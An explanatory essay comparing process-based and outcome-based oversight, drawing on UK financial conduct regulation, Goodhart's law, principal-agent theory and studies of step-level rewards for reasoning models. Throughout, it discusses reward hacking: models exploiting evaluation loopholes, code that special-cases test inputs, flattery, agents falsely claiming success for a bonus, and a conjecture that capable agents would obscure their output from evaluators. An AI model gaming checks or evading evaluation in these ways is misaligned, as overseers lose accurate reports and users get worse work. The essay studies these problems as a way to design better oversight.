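# Overseeing AI by Outcomes or by Processes: Evidence from Consumer Regulation

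## What it means to oversee by process or by outcome

Someone overseeing work can judge it by process, meaning how it is done, or by outcome, meaning what results from it. This choice arises wherever one party wants good work from another but cannot watch or understand all of it, as when a hospital oversees its surgeons or a financial regulator supervises banks. AI researchers have argued over the same choice since about 2022, because anyone who trains an AI model has to decide what to reward.

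Part of the difficulty is volume. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates the conduct of around 35,500 firms and cannot observe every sale they make. AI developers face the same problem at a faster pace. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that human evaluation gets more expensive as models write longer reasoning and take more steps per task. The paper adds that on work near the limit of human expertise, evaluators may need a model's help to find the mistakes.

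The overseer also usually knows less than the party doing the work. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, assume that a firm can work out how to achieve a good social result more easily than a government can. But firms have too little reason to spend money on that result or to share what they know.

### How a language model learns from rewards

A language model generates text using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights by training the model on a vast body of material, much of it from the internet. One of the main tools they then use to refine the model is reinforcement learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as rewarding a model for desirable outputs and penalising it for undesirable ones. The model attempts a task, a person or a program gives the attempt a numerical score as its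 reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Group relative policy optimization, a widely used algorithm, is an example. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm takes each answer's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a maths problem and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer counts for about +1.7 and each wrong one for about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of everything in the two right answers, including any bad reasoning that came before the correct number.

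A program can compare a mathematical answer with a known solution, or run code to see whether it passes tests. Most other work has no such check, so developers often use a reward model, a second model trained to predict how good an answer or a step is.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text is the chain of thought, and it gives an overseer something to judge besides the answer. Take a question $x$, written reasoning steps $z_1$ to $z_T$, and a final answer $y$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an outcome reward as

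$$R_{\text{out}}(x, y) = 1 \text{ if a checker finds } y \text{ correct, and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

and a process reward as a sum of scores for the steps,

$$R_{\text{proc}} = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T,$$

where $r_t$ is the score for step $z_t$, judged in the light of the question and the steps before it. Outcome rewards are cheap wherever an automatic checker exists, but they give no clue about which step caused a failure. Process rewards give more feedback. They are harder to collect, though, and according to the same text easier to hack if the developer specifies them badly, which is worth remembering when people present process as the safe option.

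### What a conduct regulator does

A conduct regulator oversees how firms treat their customers and behave in markets. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took over this work in April 2013. It also does some prudential regulation, which covers whether firms are financially sound. The FCA is an independent public body funded by fees from the firms it regulates. It writes rules, decides which firms may operate, supervises them and takes action against those that fall short, up to criminal prosecution.

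A regulator's process rules tell a firm which steps to take, such as giving a customer certain information before a sale. The FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor whether those customers get them.

### Process, outcome and measure

A process is the steps, reasoning and procedures that a person, firm or model uses to do a piece of work. An outcome is what results for the people or goals the work is meant to serve. A measure is a recorded figure used as a proxy for either. For example, the share of product reviews that a firm finishes on time is a process measure, while the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims is an outcome measure.

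People tend to say "outcome" when they mean "outcome measure", and much of the trouble with outcome oversight comes from the gap between the two. In home insurance, the outcome is whether a family with a flooded house gets the money it had reason to expect, soon enough to be of use, and for a fair premium. Insurers have no direct record of this, only measures such as complaints, days taken to settle a claim, and payouts as a share of premiums. The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026) warns firms that collecting data and listing metrics will not by themselves show whether customers are getting good outcomes, and that firms have to be able to explain what their figures mean.

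An AI model can similarly reach the right answer to a school maths problem through bad working. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, print a deliberately chosen bad example from one of their models. In the problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It wrote that "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day" before reaching the correct answer, 12. An automatic check of the final answer records a success, which is good enough for somebody who needed only the number but not for a pupil who needed to see how to get there. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) names such false positives as the main weakness of checking final answers, though it adds that the maths problems in its own experiments arguably exaggerate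 the weakness.

An overseer can observe the outcome directly in only a few jobs. If the whole aim is to win a game of chess, for example, the outcome is the result on the board.

Overseers of process also mostly see measures, not the work itself. A file note may record that an adviser discussed risk with the customer, but it does not show how well. A chain of thought is a similar record, and Uesato and colleagues caution that it does not necessarily represent the model's internal reasoning. Overseers therefore usually choose between records of the work and records of its results, either of which can mislead.

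### Prescribing means, results or planning

Coglianese and Lazer sort regulation by the stage at which the government steps in. A regulator can target a firm's planning, its actions, or the effects of those actions on society.

Rules aimed at the acting stage tell firms which technology to use or which steps to follow. Coglianese and Lazer call this technology-based regulation. Performance-based regulation is aimed at the effects, so it prescribes results and leaves the method open. For example, a regulator might cap workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical and let each factory decide how to stay under the cap. Management-based regulation requires firms to plan and manage their own risks.

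American meat inspection shows why a government might want the last of these. Federal inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, a method nicknamed "poke and sniff" that was poor at detecting microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued rules that made meat and poultry processors analyse their own production. Each firm had to list the hazards at every stage, find the points at which it could remove or reduce them, set a limit for each point, check that it stayed within the limit, and keep records. The department did not dictate the limits, but it could still find a firm in violation if contaminated food left the plant.

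Coglianese and Lazer argue that which approach is workable depends on how much it costs the government to measure results, how similar firms are to one another, and how much they change over time. If results are cheap to measure, the regulator can require firms to achieve them. If firms are similar and change slowly, the regulator can find out which methods work and require every firm to use them.

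| | Firms much alike and stable | Firms varied or changing |
|---|---|---|
| Results cheap to measure | Prescribe means or results | Prescribe results |
| Results costly to measure | Prescribe means | Require planning |

The table describes tendencies, other things being equal, and every approach in it has a weakness. Prescribed means can discourage firms from looking for something better. A single required result can be too strict for one firm and too lenient for another. Required planning can produce plans that firms never use. Coglianese and Lazer say that the benefits of planning are only potential until the regulator finds a way to make firms take social goals seriously in their plans and carry them out.

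Some scholars call management-based regulation "process-based", which can be confusing because prescribing means also counts as process under the definitions above. Both prescribing means and requiring planning govern what a firm does rather than what must result. The Consumer Duty spans more than one category because it requires both a result and a way of managing, namely monitoring.

Uesato and colleagues give much the same advice for AI. They write that feedback on outcomes generally suits tasks whose results can be evaluated reliably and completely, and feedback on process suits the rest. Their example is the layout of a computer chip. A developer can score a finished layout by its power consumption and area, but would need detailed expert knowledge to score each design decision. In both literatures, the choice depends on whether the overseer can measure the result and whether it knows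 what good steps look like. Oversight is hard when neither is true. For such work, Coglianese and Lazer suggest making firms manage themselves, and Uesato and colleagues suggest improving human understanding, partly with the help of AI.

### Distinctions that people confuse with this one

Process rules are often detailed and outcome rules often broad, so people commonly confuse the two distinctions, but either kind of rule can be detailed or broad. A numerical cap on chemical exposure is a detailed outcome rule, while "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers" is a broad one. "Give the customer this document before the sale" is a detailed process rule, while an instruction to analyse your hazards and choose your own limits leaves the firm much discretion. Complaints about vague rules are therefore not complaints about outcome oversight itself, and a regulator who finds its outcome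 rules too vague can write more exact ones without going back to prescribing steps.

In an essay for Ought, an organisation that builds AI research tools, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) come close to distinguishing the two kinds of oversight by timing, with process oversight before the event and outcome oversight after it. They imagine an AI adviser for business decisions. Developers who supervise outcomes would train it to make decisions that look good in hindsight, as measured by returns or some other long-term metric, while developers who supervise process would train it to imitate decisions that look good to a human supervisor in advance.

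That holds in many cases, but not all. An auditor who reviews a file a year after a sale to see whether the adviser checked the customer's income is still judging process. An overseer can also sometimes estimate a result without waiting for it. Coglianese and Lazer note that a regulator can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs, without a detector, and they count this as assessing outputs.

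Process-based supervision of an AI model, in the strict sense, means that the supervisor assesses steps or plans before the results are known. The timing matters mainly because a person who knows the result might, as Uesato and colleagues observe, defer to an evaluation of that result instead of rating the steps themselves. Even Uesato and colleagues' own step labels fell slightly short of this standard, since their annotators had a reference solution in front of them as they looked for the model's first major mistake.

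Overseeing a process can mean only watching behaviour or also shaping it. A developer can read a model's chain of thought without changing the model, or can score the chain of thought and use the score in training. Only the second changes what the model will write next time. The same scoring tool can be used with or without training. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) built a model that scores the steps of maths solutions. They used it to pick the best of 256 candidate solutions from a model whose weights stayed the same, and also to supply rewards during training.

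Regulators, too, both monitor behaviour and try to change it. The FCA's *What we do* describes enforcement as helping to change behaviour by making it clear that breaking the rules has real consequences. A regulator can attach those consequences to a missed step as easily as to a bad result. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, contrast regulation that treats a firm as a black box and relies on the threat of penalties with regulation that targets the firm's management directly, but both kinds try to shape what the firm does.

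This difference matters for gaming, which means raising a measure while what it is supposed to represent stays the same or gets worse. A firm has little reason to distort a figure that nobody acts on, and a score that is never used in training does not influence a model. Once there are consequences, Goodhart's law applies, meaning that a measure tends to lose its value when people make it a target.

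### Five hard cases

Insurers review their products to check, among other things, that they suit the people who buy them. A report that every review finished on schedule is a process measure, whatever the firm calls it. In June 2024 the FCA published its findings on the board and committee papers of 20 larger insurance firms, which it had requested as evidence of how they monitored customers' outcomes. The papers often concentrated on how many reviews the firm had completed and how promptly. The FCA objected that a low number of overdue value assessments does not show that customers are getting fair value. Two years later the FCA looked at firms across several sectors and still found some that used review completion, or conversion rates, as a proxy for customer outcomes. A review's findings may be excellent evidence about outcomes, but the insurers' papers rarely included them.

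If customers pay £100 million in premiums for a product and the insurer pays out £20 million in claims, the claims ratio is 20%, and it is fair to ask what customers got for the other £80 million. The ratio is a useful outcome measure, but it doesn't capture everything that happens to customers. It may be low because there were unusually few claims that year, or because the policy covers a rare disaster. It can be high even if everyone who claimed faced miserable delays. Because it is an average over all customers, it can also hide a group that fares much worse than the rest. The FCA's 2024 review noted that boards sometimes did not see loss ratios, a closely related figure.

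A passed software test is an outcome measure, because the test compares what a program does with what it should do, regardless of how the programmer or the model wrote the code. The outcome itself is software that works for its users, including on inputs that no test covers. A program that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected values would pass but be useless to them. This is a practical worry, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models finding loopholes in evaluations has become more common. A company policy of running the tests before every release is a process rule, because it governs the release procedure, even though the test results are evidence about the code.

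Approving a plan in advance is process oversight, because the approver judges the plan and the reasoning behind it before there are any results to observe. It is arguably also an indirect form of outcome oversight, since people approve plans for the results they expect. Approving a plan may not oblige anyone to follow it. Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to draw up plans for using less, and a state-authorised planner must certify each plan, but as Coglianese and Lazer describe the law, firms don't have to carry the plans out. Oversight becomes a mix of process and outcome when forecasts are used to make some of the choices. Stuhlmüller and Byun describe an adviser that imitates decisions people made in foresight but uses predicted long-term metrics to pick among several that look equally good. They place it between process and outcome, where they expect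 most real systems to end up.

The AI literature is divided on whether labelling a reasoning step good because it tends to lead to right answers is process or outcome supervision. Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They estimate it automatically by having a model finish the solution several times from that step and checking the answers. They call the method process supervision because it scores each step. It would also count as process supervision under the definition in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), in which process supervision gives a reward at each step, while outcome supervision gives only a total for the whole attempt.

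By the definitions used here, the label is an outcome measure applied to each step, because it measures whether success tends to follow the step, not whether the step is sound. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about scorers trained on such labels, which "remain inherently tied to outcome signals". *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes judging whether the current step is correct from predicting whether the final answer will be correct. These can differ, since a model may recover from a wrong step or make a mistake after a right one. In the paper's experiments, scorers trained on the predictive labels were worse at locating wrong steps than scorers trained on human judgements.

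There is also a mathematical reason not to define the distinction by how often a model is rewarded. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) derives the condition under which training on step rewards produces behaviour that is also best for the final result. Actions are compared by the total step rewards they lead to, not by their individual scores, and every action with the highest total, including any that tie, must be among the best for the final result. Developers can construct step rewards that meet this condition. They can therefore reward a model at every step while still training it only for the final result, with whatever incentive to game the final check that brings. The distinction depends instead on the overseer's grounds for calling a step good.

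Anyone choosing between the two kinds of oversight needs to know whether judging by outcomes reveals harms that process rules miss, and whether it encourages gaming that improves the figures without making the people they describe any better off.

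## Why rewarding a measure leads to gaming

Economists and psychologists described this problem long before AI researchers encountered it. In the early 1970s central banks began targeting the money supply to control inflation. Of the several definitions of the money supply, each country tended to choose the one that had so far had the most stable relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had targeted.

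In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls telling a conference in Sydney that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". The catchier version of the law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's rewording from 1997. Goodhart meant the original as a throwaway line. It rested on limited observation, and he concedes that the oil shock and other disturbances of 1973–74 would have somewhat weakened the statistical relationships he had observed anyway. He also notes that authorities want to show that they met the targets they set, so they may ignore it when they see the people they regulate manipulating the figures.

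According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), the American psychologist Donald Campbell noticed the problem even earlier. Under Campbell's law, the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it tends to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". If an insurer rewards quick settlements, Goodhart's law predicts that settlement times will become a poor guide to service, while Campbell's law also predicts that the service itself will suffer.

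### Four ways a measure comes apart from its goal

Neither law explains why this happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

The *regressional* problem arises because a measure usually reflects the goal plus some error, so anyone who picks the highest scores also picks large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest is probably not the best. If errors on a test vary as much as true ability, and the two follow independent bell curves, someone who scores 20 points above average is, on average, only 10 points above average in ability. An overseer can allow for this by discounting high scores, but any inexact measure will have the problem.

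In the extremal case, a relationship that holds in the normal range may fail outside it. Short waits in a restaurant usually mean a well-run kitchen, but if a stew arrives thirty seconds after a customer orders it, the kitchen cooked it beforehand.

In the causal form of gaming, changing a measure breaks its link to the goal. Pupils normally get good grades by learning, but a teacher can change the grades in the register without the pupils learning anything.

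Gaming is adversarial when someone with different aims exploits the measure. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) retells a case from French-colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

Selection errors and extreme values can mislead an overseer even when nobody is gaming the measure. A regulator that ranks insurers by complaints will put some firms at the top that were merely lucky. Punishing people would not prevent this error, whereas in Hanoi the rat bounty itself caused the problem.

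### Bonuses when part of the job goes unmeasured

People can also game a measure without any trickery, by working hard at the parts of the job it covers and neglecting the rest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out an economic model of this. One of its examples is the dispute over paying American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought that teachers would work harder, while opponents thought that they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication to drill the basic skills in the tests.

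In the model an employer, called the principal, needs a worker, called the agent, to do several tasks. The worker's pay is

$$w = \alpha x + \beta,$$

where $x$ is measured performance, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bonus and $\beta$ is fixed pay. In the version that matters most here, the worker finds an hour on one task exactly as tiring as an hour on any other. The worker doesn't mind working up to a point, so fixed pay alone still buys some hours, and the worker will divide them however the employer asks. Now suppose that only one task affects $x$. Any positive $\alpha$ makes an hour on that task pay better than an hour on the rest, and a worker who cares only about pay and effort will move every hour to it.

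For example, a claims handler has 10 hours to split between speed ($a$) and fairness ($b$), and the value to customers is $\sqrt{ab}$.

| Hours on speed | Hours on fairness | Value to customers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.0 |

On a flat salary, the handler is willing to split the 10 hours evenly between speed and fairness, which is best for customers. A bonus for speed alone gives the handler a reason to spend all 10 hours on speed, which is worst for customers. Even if the bonus also persuaded the handler to work two more hours, customers would be no better off, because 12 hours of speed with no fairness are still worth nothing to them.

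Most people care at least a little about doing the job properly. Suppose the handler also values the customers' results, and maximises $\sqrt{ab} + sa$, where $s$ is the bonus for each hour spent on speed. With no bonus, the handler spends 5 hours on each task. With a bonus of 0.75, the handler spends 8 hours on speed and 2 on fairness, and with a bonus of 1.33, 9 and 1. A stronger incentive on the measured task draws more effort from the unmeasured one. Each further hour moved harms customers more than the one before. The first lowers their results by about 0.1, and the last by 3.

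Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if a job is worthless when the worker neglects the unmeasured task, the best contract of this form has no bonus. They think this explains why home remodelling contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, while commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial buyers can better specify and check quality, so they can pay for speed more safely.

Besides dropping the bonus, an employer can monitor quality, restrict the other things a worker may do, or give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. If working on the measured task makes the other task easier, rewarding the measured one can improve both. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on the electronics industry that fits the model. In that research, the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used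 independent representatives. Other theories might also predict this result.

Fixed pay has no useful counterpart in reinforcement learning. Group relative policy optimization compares answers with one another, so the model learns nothing when they all get the same reward. Developers who train this way have to reward some answers more than others, so they need a measure.

### A formal definition of a hackable reward

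Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is safe to train on an imperfect reward. They describe an agent's behaviour as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect under the true reward function, and $J_2(\pi)$ the total under the proxy that the developer actually uses. The two reward functions are hackable if the available policies include some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

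$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In other words, some switch of policy improves the proxy score while making the true result worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher on the proxy than another while being worth less to the owner.

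That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. If it cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, its proxy score and true value are both 0.5. If it instead cleans the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen always, its proxy score falls to 0.4 but its true value rises to 1.4.

The main theorem generalises this. It assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. It also assumes that the set of policies contains an "open set", which roughly means that the agent can adjust the probabilities of its actions slightly in any direction. Under these conditions, two reward functions that each distinguish between at least some policies are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and if two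 such sums rank policies differently, some small adjustment raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds for the set of policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, because that set also contains an open set.

The result is different for a finite list of policies. As long as at least two of them behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward and does not give every policy the same score. Language models normally choose words at random according to probabilities, so they are more like the first case. But a model's weights may not be able to adjust every probability independently, so the theorem doesn't strictly settle the question for them.

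The definition is also very demanding. It treats a tiny loss the same as a disaster, and it includes conflicts between rewards that training would never come across. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem shows that an imperfect reward nearly always leaves room for gaming, but not how often an agent will find it.

### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

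Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, try to predict which way an AI model will go. They adapt the multitask model, with the developer as principal and the AI model as agent, and make five assumptions:

- The quality of the work has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and tone.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the work has.
- The agent responds to the evaluation.
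- The agent's resources are finite.
- When the agent can combine tools, the number of dimensions grows at least in line with the number of pairs of tools.

They also assume that the agent behaves as if it maximises a weighted sum of the dimensions. Let $w_i$ be what dimension $i$ is worth to the developer, $r_i$ the reward it earns, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, how far the reward, rather than the developer's own goals, drives the agent. The agent's weight on a measured dimension is $\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i$, and its weight on an unmeasured one is only $(1-\lambda)w_i$. Dividing the agent's weight by $w_i$ gives a "distortion index" for each dimension.

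The claims handler example fits this model better if the value to customers is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$. Speed and fairness are each worth 1, speed earns a reward of 2, fairness earns none, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The weights are then 1.5 for speed and 0.5 for fairness, so the handler's best choice is to spend 9 hours on speed and 1 on fairness. The value to customers falls from about 4.5 to 4.

Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into an unmeasured dimension than the developer would want and typically puts in less, and that the overall result is worse than it could have been. They call this an equilibrium because it is the agent's best response to the evaluation, so patching one loophole leaves the rest of the problem in place. Most of this follows from the assumed weights, and they acknowledge that it is an instance of Holmstrom and Milgrom's result. They add the claim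 that a developer can calculate the index before releasing a model, because developers can inspect a reward model as employers can't with most human incentives.

Whether a measured dimension receives too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other dimensions. Their corollary that it receives too little whenever its reward is below its true worth is therefore wrong as stated. If speed earns only 0.8 in the example above, the weights are 0.9 and 0.5, and the handler still spends about 7.6 hours on speed instead of 5.

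Wang and Huang also predict that hacking gets steadily worse as developers give an agent more tools. If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions of quality and 40 tools create at least 820. An evaluation budget that covers five dimensions per tool would cover 50 of the 55, but only 200 of the 820. This fall in coverage follows from their assumptions, but the harm it does depends on how important the uncovered dimensions are. They conjecture, without a full proof, that a sufficiently capable agent will start working to make its output harder to evaluate.

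These predictions have had little testing. Wang and Huang run no experiments. They point out that the theory fits two tendencies of language models, flattering users and writing at needless length, but both were already known, so this is a weak test. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, calculates its own version of the distortion index from which qualities an evaluation checks. Any unchecked quality gets the maximum distortion by definition, so the calculation applies the theory without testing it.

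*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) found that models trained on two symmetrically combined rewards settled on whichever was easier to earn, which was never correctness in those settings. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), an AI agent received a bonus for claiming success, and nobody checked the claim. Its work was no better or worse than without the bonus, so the principal paid the bonus and got nothing in return. This supports the view that rewarding a claim leads agents to make it, but it doesn't show effort moving from one task to another. Neither the predicted ranking of dimensions nor the effect of adding tools appears to have been tested directly yet.

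### Process measures are open to gaming too

All of this theory applies to measures of process as well as outcomes. Manheim and Garrabrant's analysis covers any figure used as a proxy for a goal. Skalse and colleagues define rewards over actions in situations, so their theorem applies whether each step is scored or only the result.

If the insurer replaces its speed bonus with a bonus for completing a fairness checklist on every claim, handlers can tick all the boxes without thinking about the customer. Similarly, a developer who rewards a model's reasoning steps is rewarding whatever the scorer rates highly, which may not be sound reasoning.

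In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that human ratings, AI ratings and automatic checks all compress a complicated goal into a simple score. An automatic check of the final answer gives the same reward to careful reasoning and to a lucky guess with made-up working. Scoring the steps can separate the two, but the scorer will also miss some kinds of error.

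If the goal is a good result for customers, a process measure can be further from that goal than an outcome measure. The checklist is a proxy for careful handling, which is a means to a fair settlement. But controlling the process can remove some opportunities for gaming. For example, a handler who needs a colleague's signature for every rejection can't save time by rejecting claims in bulk.

### Why many imperfect measures still work

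People reward imperfect measures all the time, often with good results. When Holmstrom and Milgrom were writing, McDonald's and Burger King franchised about 70% of their restaurants, and the franchisees kept at least 90% of sales. AI training doesn't always go wrong either. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising deliberately imperfect rewards did not lead to hacking in four of nine settings.

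Whether rewarding a measure leads to gaming depends partly on how closely the measure and the goal are tied, especially at the highest scores. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that pushing the measure too far can be either useless for the goal or harmful to it, depending on how common very large discrepancies between the two are. For example, if examiners make small marking errors, the top candidates will still be good. But if a few weak candidates have stolen the answers, they may get the highest marks, even though marks and ability are closely related in the class as a whole.

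A measure must also remain linked to the goal once it is rewarded. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law concerns relationships that are real but depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. A measure's good record from before it was rewarded is therefore weak evidence that it will remain reliable afterward.

The harm from gaming also depends on the strength of the incentive. In the claims example, a small bonus shifted little effort and did customers almost no harm. Longer training can have the same effect as a larger bonus. In one of the settings in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, the assumed true reward rose at first, then fell towards 0.19 as training continued, although a better policy would have earned 0.83. Stopping earlier would have avoided much of the loss, but a developer who could see only the proxy would have had no obvious reason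 to stop.

The risk of gaming also depends on how many ways the agent can find to raise the measure. A claims handler who can only work faster or slower is easier to reward safely than one who can also close difficult claims and reopen them as new ones. Overseers can forbid the tricks they know about and check for them, but a more capable agent may find others. A measure that has worked well with one agent may therefore not be safe with a more capable one.

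## Scoring answers and scoring steps when AI models are trained to reason

Researchers have compared outcome-based and process-based supervision mostly on maths problems, because a program can check the answer and a person can check the working. Early experiments in 2022 and 2023 increasingly favoured scoring steps. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek got strong results by scoring only answers, and by 2026 several groups were scoring both.

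### How each kind of score works

Where no program can check the answer and award a 1 or a 0, the developer can train an outcome reward model, which reads the question $x$, the reasoning steps $z_1$ to $z_T$ and the answer $y$, and gives the whole solution one score:

$$s = S(x, z_1, \dots, z_T, y).$$

A process reward model instead scores each step:

$$r_t = P(x, z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}, z_t).$$

To compare whole solutions, the developer has to combine the step scores. The developer can add them, or treat each score as the probability that the step is correct and multiply them to estimate the probability that every step is correct. Multiplying penalizes long solutions, since ten steps that each score 0.95 have a product of about 0.60. Some developers instead use the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution.

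Suppose the question is "What is 16/64 of 200?" and the answer is 50. One solution divides 16 and 64 by 16 to get 1/4, then takes a quarter of 200 to get 50. A second crosses out the two 6s to get 1/4, and also reaches 50. A third simplifies the fraction properly but then gives a quarter of 200 as 40. A careful human marker counts every step from the first mistake onwards as wrong.

| Solution | Outcome reward | Step scores | Sum | Product |
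|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound working, answer 50 | 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Crosses out the 6s, answer 50 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound first step, answer 40 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |

Crossing out digits happens to work for 16/64, but it turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. An outcome reward reinforces the trick as strongly as the proper method, while step scores discourage it. But if the developer adds up the step scores, the solution with the wrong answer scores higher than the one that got the right answer by luck. A teacher might agree with that ranking, but someone who only needed the right answer would not.

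### Grade-school problems in 2022

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. For each model, they counted wrong answers and had annotators count how many of 200 solutions with right answers contained a faulty step.

In the most outcome-based method, the model started from only five worked examples. It wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers trained it on those with the right answer, then repeated the cycle. In the process-based method, the model learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. At test time the model again wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one.

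| Training | How the final solution was picked | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitate human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Reward right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitate human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

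The two training methods produced nearly the same share of wrong answers, but the model that learned from answers alone was much more likely to reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Supervising it also took far less work, because a final answer takes one to four tokens (short pieces of text) and a full solution takes hundreds.

The outcome reward model was trained only on labels showing whether a solution's final answer was right, but its predictions agreed with human labels of individual steps more often (85% of the time) than with final-answer labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. When they trained the outcome-based model with this reward model instead of a plain answer check, faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

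The figures for faulty reasoning are noisy because annotators often disagreed. With majority voting, the rate for imitation is 4.8% if both annotators must find a mistake and 18.0% if one is enough. The corresponding rates for outcome training are 7.9% and 31.7%.

The share of wrong answers measures accuracy, while faulty reasoning behind right answers is closer to a safety concern because an easy check misses it. Still, bad working in a school problem is very different from harmful conduct. Uesato and colleagues also expect scores for answers and scores for steps to agree more in maths than elsewhere, since a wrong step usually spoils the answer. By contrast, an assistant that manipulates its users may get better satisfaction ratings as a result.

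### 800,000 step labels

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI researchers repeated the comparison with a version of GPT-4 and a harder set of problems called MATH. They paid people to mark steps as positive, neutral or negative, up to the first mistake. After filtering, they had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They mostly showed the labellers solutions that their current process reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these, so the labels could be used to correct it.

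The researchers had each reward model pick one of many solutions to each problem, and counted how often the pick had the right answer. The process reward model's picks had the right answer on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. The outcome reward model did clearly worse, and only slightly better than a majority vote. The researchers did not use the reward models to train the model that solved the problems.

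The process reward model's lead grew as the number of candidate solutions increased. A bigger pool holds more wrong solutions that look good, and the process reward model seems to have picked these less often. It also led on 234 questions from recent American school exams and maths contests, which could not have been in the solver's training data. With 100 candidates per question, it got 72.9% right, against 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

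The two reward models had learned from different solutions, and the outcome reward model from about ten times as many, so the researchers ran a controlled version with smaller models, using their large process reward model in place of human labellers. They trained three kinds of reward model on identical solutions. The first learned from the large model's score for each step, the second from its score for the whole solution, and the third from a check of the final answer alone.

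Step scores worked best at every amount of data. The whole-solution verdict also worked better than the answer check, because the large model could reject solutions that reached the right answer by luck. Process supervision therefore seems to have helped both by catching lucky answers and by showing where wrong solutions made their mistakes.

The OpenAI researchers attributed the earlier study's small difference in final answers to its small number of step labels. Uesato and colleagues had fewer than 10,000. In the OpenAI data, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and a clear difference appeared only as the researchers added more step labels.

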